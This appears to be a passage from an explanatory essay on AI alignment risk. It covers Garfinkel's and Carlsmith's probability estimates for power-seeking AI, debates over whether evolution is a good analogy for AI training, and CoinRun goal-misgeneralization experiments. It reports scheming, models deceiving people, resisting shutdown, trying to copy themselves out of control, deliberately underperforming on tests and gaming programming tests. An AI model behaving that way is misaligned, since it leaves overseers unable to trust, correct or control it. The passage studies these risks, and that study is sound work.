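### 15% against 40%

Garfinkel gave his own probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, and he named the third as the most important point of disagreement.

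| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Garfinkel | Carlsmith's figure divided by Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3. Unsafe but attractive systems are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
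| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 13 |

Replacing only Carlsmith's 40% with Garfinkel's 15% cuts Carlsmith's total from about 5% to about 2%. Using 40% in Garfinkel's estimate raises his total from 0.4% to 1.1%. Most of the gap between their totals therefore comes from the other premises, especially the one about when APS systems become possible.

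Garfinkel's 15% reflects his view of alignment as a whole, not his view of the evolution example in particular. That wider view includes a distrust of talk about "objectives", which he thinks makes harmless behaviour sound like a delicate balance, as if designers had to strap thousands of rockets to an object without moving it. A couch potato makes plans and understands what power is, yet he is harmless without any such balancing. Carlsmith replied that the hard task is to build something equally unthreatening that also outperforms people at science, hacking or military strategy, though he conceded that some very good scientists are rather like couch potatoes.

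Garfinkel also doubts that training would gradually turn a helpful assistant into a would-be conqueror without anyone noticing, because the versions in between would make clumsy grabs for power and people would have to keep rewarding them. He considers it an open question whether dangerous AI systems are like plane crashes, which happen unless engineers take great care, or like exploding trousers, which no sensible manufacturing process would produce.

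Carlsmith liked the comparison, but he was less worried about visibly bad behaviour than about people rewarding good behaviour from a system that behaved well only to gain power later. He called this "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

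## Does the lesson carry over to trained AI systems?

Even if selection failed to make people want what it favoured, AI developers might avoid the same failure, because they make AI systems differently from how evolution made people. How much we can learn about AI from the human example depends on which differences between the two processes matter.

### Genomes, brains and networks

Evolution selects genomes and never adjusts what a particular person wants. A genome helps to build a brain that finds some things pleasant and others painful, and the brain then learns from experience what to pursue. As Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), training an AI system resembles only this last step, because gradient descent changes the network itself.

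| Process | What it changes | What guides it | Who can step in along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Genomes | Which genes leave more copies | Nobody |
| Learning during a human life | The brain | Inborn rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain | Parents, teachers and the person |
| AI training | The network's weights | A scoring rule that designers choose | The developers |

In a later post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Natural selection acts on the result once a generation, and each child's brain then starts learning from scratch, helped only by what culture passes on.

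Pope therefore thinks that people trying to predict what AI systems will value should mainly study how humans come to value things during their lives. There are billions of people to study, whereas the human species evolved once, under pressures that nobody can now measure precisely. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* gives about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and the rest to other sources, such as economics and experiments on AI. Pope later added that he had moved a lot of weight to the experiments. One commenter asked whether a snake with human intelligence, raised among people, would share 96% of human values. Pope replied that the snake would probably value very different things, because it would not find the same things rewarding. His percentages measure how informative each comparison is about AI, not how much genes contribute to what people want.

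The comparison with human learning is more hopeful, but people's objectives also differ from the criterion that trained their brains. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a world without them, and Pope doubts that giving this person great power would change that. But suppose a button would stimulate a person's reward system as strongly as possible and also kill a member of their family. Most people would not press it, although pressing it would score highest by the training criterion. Pope counts this as misalignment between people and their rewards. It is also a problem with search in Carlsmith's sense, even though most of us are glad that people are like this.

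Garfinkel raised a different doubt about the comparison in his review for Open Philanthropy. Building something like the International Space Station takes thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI takes over such work as a loose network of models, the serious faults may come from how developers connect the models, and institutions may be a better guide than human evolution. Carlsmith agreed that this was important, but he expected that when developers need machine learning even for basic mental tasks, a lot of the useful thinking would happen inside the individual models, where both of his problems can still arise.

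### A goal that no ancestor could have had

Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have it and others don't. If 1,000 early humans have no idea what a gene is, none of them can want to spread genes, so selection cannot favour that desire, whichever 500 of them leave descendants. Pope concludes that evolution had next to no chance of giving people that goal. He quotes Hubinger and colleagues, who explain that early humans could not infer from their senses how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To aim at fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which the genome would have had to specify. Food and pain are much easier to specify because the senses detect them directly.

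By 2025, Carlsmith was citing this difference as a reason for some optimism. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he points out that developers first train today's AI models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models need to understand early on what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". A system can understand such ideas without caring about them, like the imagined agents that understood people but wanted bananas. Still, Carlsmith thinks that an idea the system understands this early is more likely to become part of what it wants.

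In the comments on Pope's 2022 post, Wei Dai suggested that evolution had succeeded by lowering its aim until it found something easy enough, and that it had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that a bad one would cause a global catastrophe. Nora Belrose replied that evolution suggests alignment should be easy. People get frequent feedback about food, sex, love and revenge, but little about the spread of their genes, which happens largely after they die. Belrose argued that evolution gave people the goals with frequent feedback, which are easy to learn, and that they pursue those goals fairly reliably.

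Dai then asked how the philosopher Nick Bostrom could care about the very distant future if people's values come only from frequent feedback. Belrose answered that people needed thousands of years of culture to develop such concerns, and that developers could train AI systems to imitate the human thinking behind them. Developers can also reward something easy to learn instead of what they really want, but that is a proxy, so Carlsmith's "problems with proxies" apply.

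### New training runs and new options

In the 2023 post, Pope also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" humans in the Stone Age and then "deployed" them in the modern world. Each brain learns throughout its life, so a modern person is a new training run on new data. If so, birth control doesn't show what happens when an already trained system meets a new situation.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that if what people want depends so heavily on the details of each run, we should worry about the same dependence in AI, since developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. Pope's distinction also doesn't cover some cases. For example, a woman who was 30 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 had formed many of her desires before she could take it.

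Mowshowitz adds that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness deliberately, everyone would have treated that as evidence about AI, so the fact that they don't must be evidence too. He is right, but the evidence may be very weak. Suppose selection is equally likely to be good or bad at instilling the goal it selects for. Humans will certainly lack the goal if selection is bad at this, but they will lack it with 99% probability even if selection is good at it, because their ancestors had no concept of a gene. Learning that humans lack the goal then raises the probability that selection is bad at instilling goals from 50% to only 50.3%.

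Steven Byrnes, who also finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training, replaces it with a story about a designer. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, wanting them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn and inborn rewards for things like eating sweet food when hungry and avoiding injury. She tests them in the Africa of that time, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, and nobody offering their life savings to donate sperm. Ev stands for the AI programmers, and a person's learning over one lifetime stands for a training run.

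Once the story includes a designer, the human example illustrates problems with proxies as well as problems with search. Ev rewarded sweetness as a stand-in for good food, so the taste for ice cream is a problem with proxies, like the boat that went in circles for points. Byrnes also mentions that he does not want to take cocaine, although it would stimulate his reward system. This is a problem with search, because his brain has not adopted the criterion that trained it.

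Byrnes expects more surprises from AI systems that can invent new technology, because they will keep creating situations that nobody tested. He supports testing before release but doubts it can provide much confidence, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has little idea what humanity will do in future. He remains mostly pessimistic, but thinks watching and correcting systems while they run would make a bigger difference, because Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years.

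*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes another comparison in which a person directs the process. A breeder chooses animals for the behaviour people want, so breeding is a better model of human oversight than natural selection is. But a breeder has to wait for chance to produce a useful variation, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change the weights. Byrnes also worries about AI systems that learn to invent things their developers did not foresee, and a breeder's dogs never do this.

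### From the wrong door to world conquest

Garfinkel accepts that training can go wrong in the way the maze example suggests. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he imagines trainers who penalise a system whenever it comes close to walking through a door marked "EXIT". All the signs in training are green. In a new building with red signs, the system may walk through the doors, because it has only learned to avoid doors with green signs.

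Garfinkel doubts that mistakes like this could add up to world conquest. If trainers consistently penalised every form of violence and coercion they saw, the system would have to generalise extremely badly to end up conquering the world. Very few possible behaviours would achieve that, so a random error is unlikely to produce one. Something would have to push training strongly in that direction, and he sees no obvious reason to expect that.

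To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose that taking over the world requires 20 different forbidden acts, and that for each act there is a 10% chance that bad generalisation leaves the system willing to do it. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is willing to do all 20 is one in 100 billion billion. But the errors need not be independent, because a system that wants power and can plan might do all 20 for the same reason.

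Carlsmith's replies concern systems of this kind. He points out that a system can learn to plan by trial and error and then plan actions that nobody rewarded. His greater worry is scheming, in which a system behaves well only to get power later. This worry applies here because trainers who reward the good behaviour would also strengthen the bad reasoning behind it. On this account, scheming would push training towards conquest, but Carlsmith does not say in his reply how likely training is to produce scheming.

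Garfinkel also describes a system that learns to avoid violence and to stay away from the one door marked "FIRE EXIT" in its training environment. In a new building, it uses other fire exits but remains non-violent. Its objectives are faulty, yet it doesn't seek power. Carlsmith calls this a useful example and agrees that giving too little weight to a rule about doors seems much less likely to lead to power-seeking than, roughly, wanting to bring about some outcome.

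### The agents that ran past the coin

The video game CoinRun is a real counterpart to the maze. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and hitting an obstacle kills the character instantly. The agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin, so the criterion is right if the designers want an agent that collects coins.

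In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers separately counted agents that died or got stuck, treating these as failures of skill. The rest could play the game well but were pursuing the wrong goal.

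An agent on its way to the end will sometimes run into the coin by accident. The researchers estimated how often this happens by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this estimate predicted, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent (55.50%). The trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Suppose instead that the baseline agent collected coins only by accident, and that the trained agent went after the coin in some levels, always getting it, and otherwise collected it by accident as often as the baseline did. It would then have gone after the coin in only about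 8% of levels, since 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.555 is about 0.59.

More varied training helps a lot. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The designers did not have to show it every possible position, but they did have to know what to vary, as with the arrow in the maze.

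This is a problem with search if the designer wants the agents to get the coin, rather than just reach the end. The scoring rule never rewarded reaching the end without the coin. The experiment doesn't show that the agents had an objective in any rich sense, since a habit of moving right could produce much the same behaviour. These agents also learned from a simple game, without the human concepts that Carlsmith expects language models to pick up from text.

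### Evidence from language models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using evolution as evidence about AI to guessing that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. Almost any direct evidence about that war would be a better guide. The post says such broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little other evidence, but argues that we now have much more direct evidence from AI systems.

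Some of this evidence is encouraging. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith notes that developers easily got quite human-like, well-behaved models out of fairly basic training with human feedback, and that the good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations somewhat unlike those in training. He also criticises people who treat the strange behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard but do not treat the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy.

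In a 2023 post, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and predicts that none of the advances will interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. For example, he expects methods of training on human feedback to keep working when developers find a better way to divide computing power between model size and training data. Mowshowitz accepts that the techniques' success so far is some evidence, but he expects them to fail when systems become much more capable. Comparisons between the existing models cannot test this, because those models had similar levels of capability.

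Carlsmith also lists discouraging cases, in which models deceived people, resisted being shut down, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control or deliberately did badly on tests. In 2025 he thought they mostly did so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful, playing a role or finishing the task, though some may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal.

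It is often hard to tell which of Carlsmith's two problems caused behaviour like this. A model might cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. If its training rewarded passing the tests by any means, the criterion was bad and this is a problem with proxies. If the graders caught and penalised every cheat, but the model still came to care only about finishing, it is a problem with search. The cheating looks the same in both cases, so we would need to know what the training had rewarded. The behaviour of the model whose honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted looks more like a problem with proxies, because the model seems to have been pursuing the score.

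Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current methods give AI systems strange motives. Some of the reasoning that Apollo and OpenAI recorded in their research on scheming gave him the impression of an alien mind. But he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such motives would lead a superintelligent AI to take over and create a world with basically no value to humans. He thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue in the situations it actually meets, not one whose goals they would trust with unlimited power. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though it misclassifies certain altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

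That refusal would have to hold the first time a failure could be catastrophic, and strange motives make it harder to predict whether it will. Carlsmith also worries about systems that only pretend to be aligned during training, or that technically stick to their refusals but find another way to go rogue. He thinks it might be possible to rely on such refusals in smarter-than-human AI systems with alien motives, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" and wants to stop depending on them as soon as possible.
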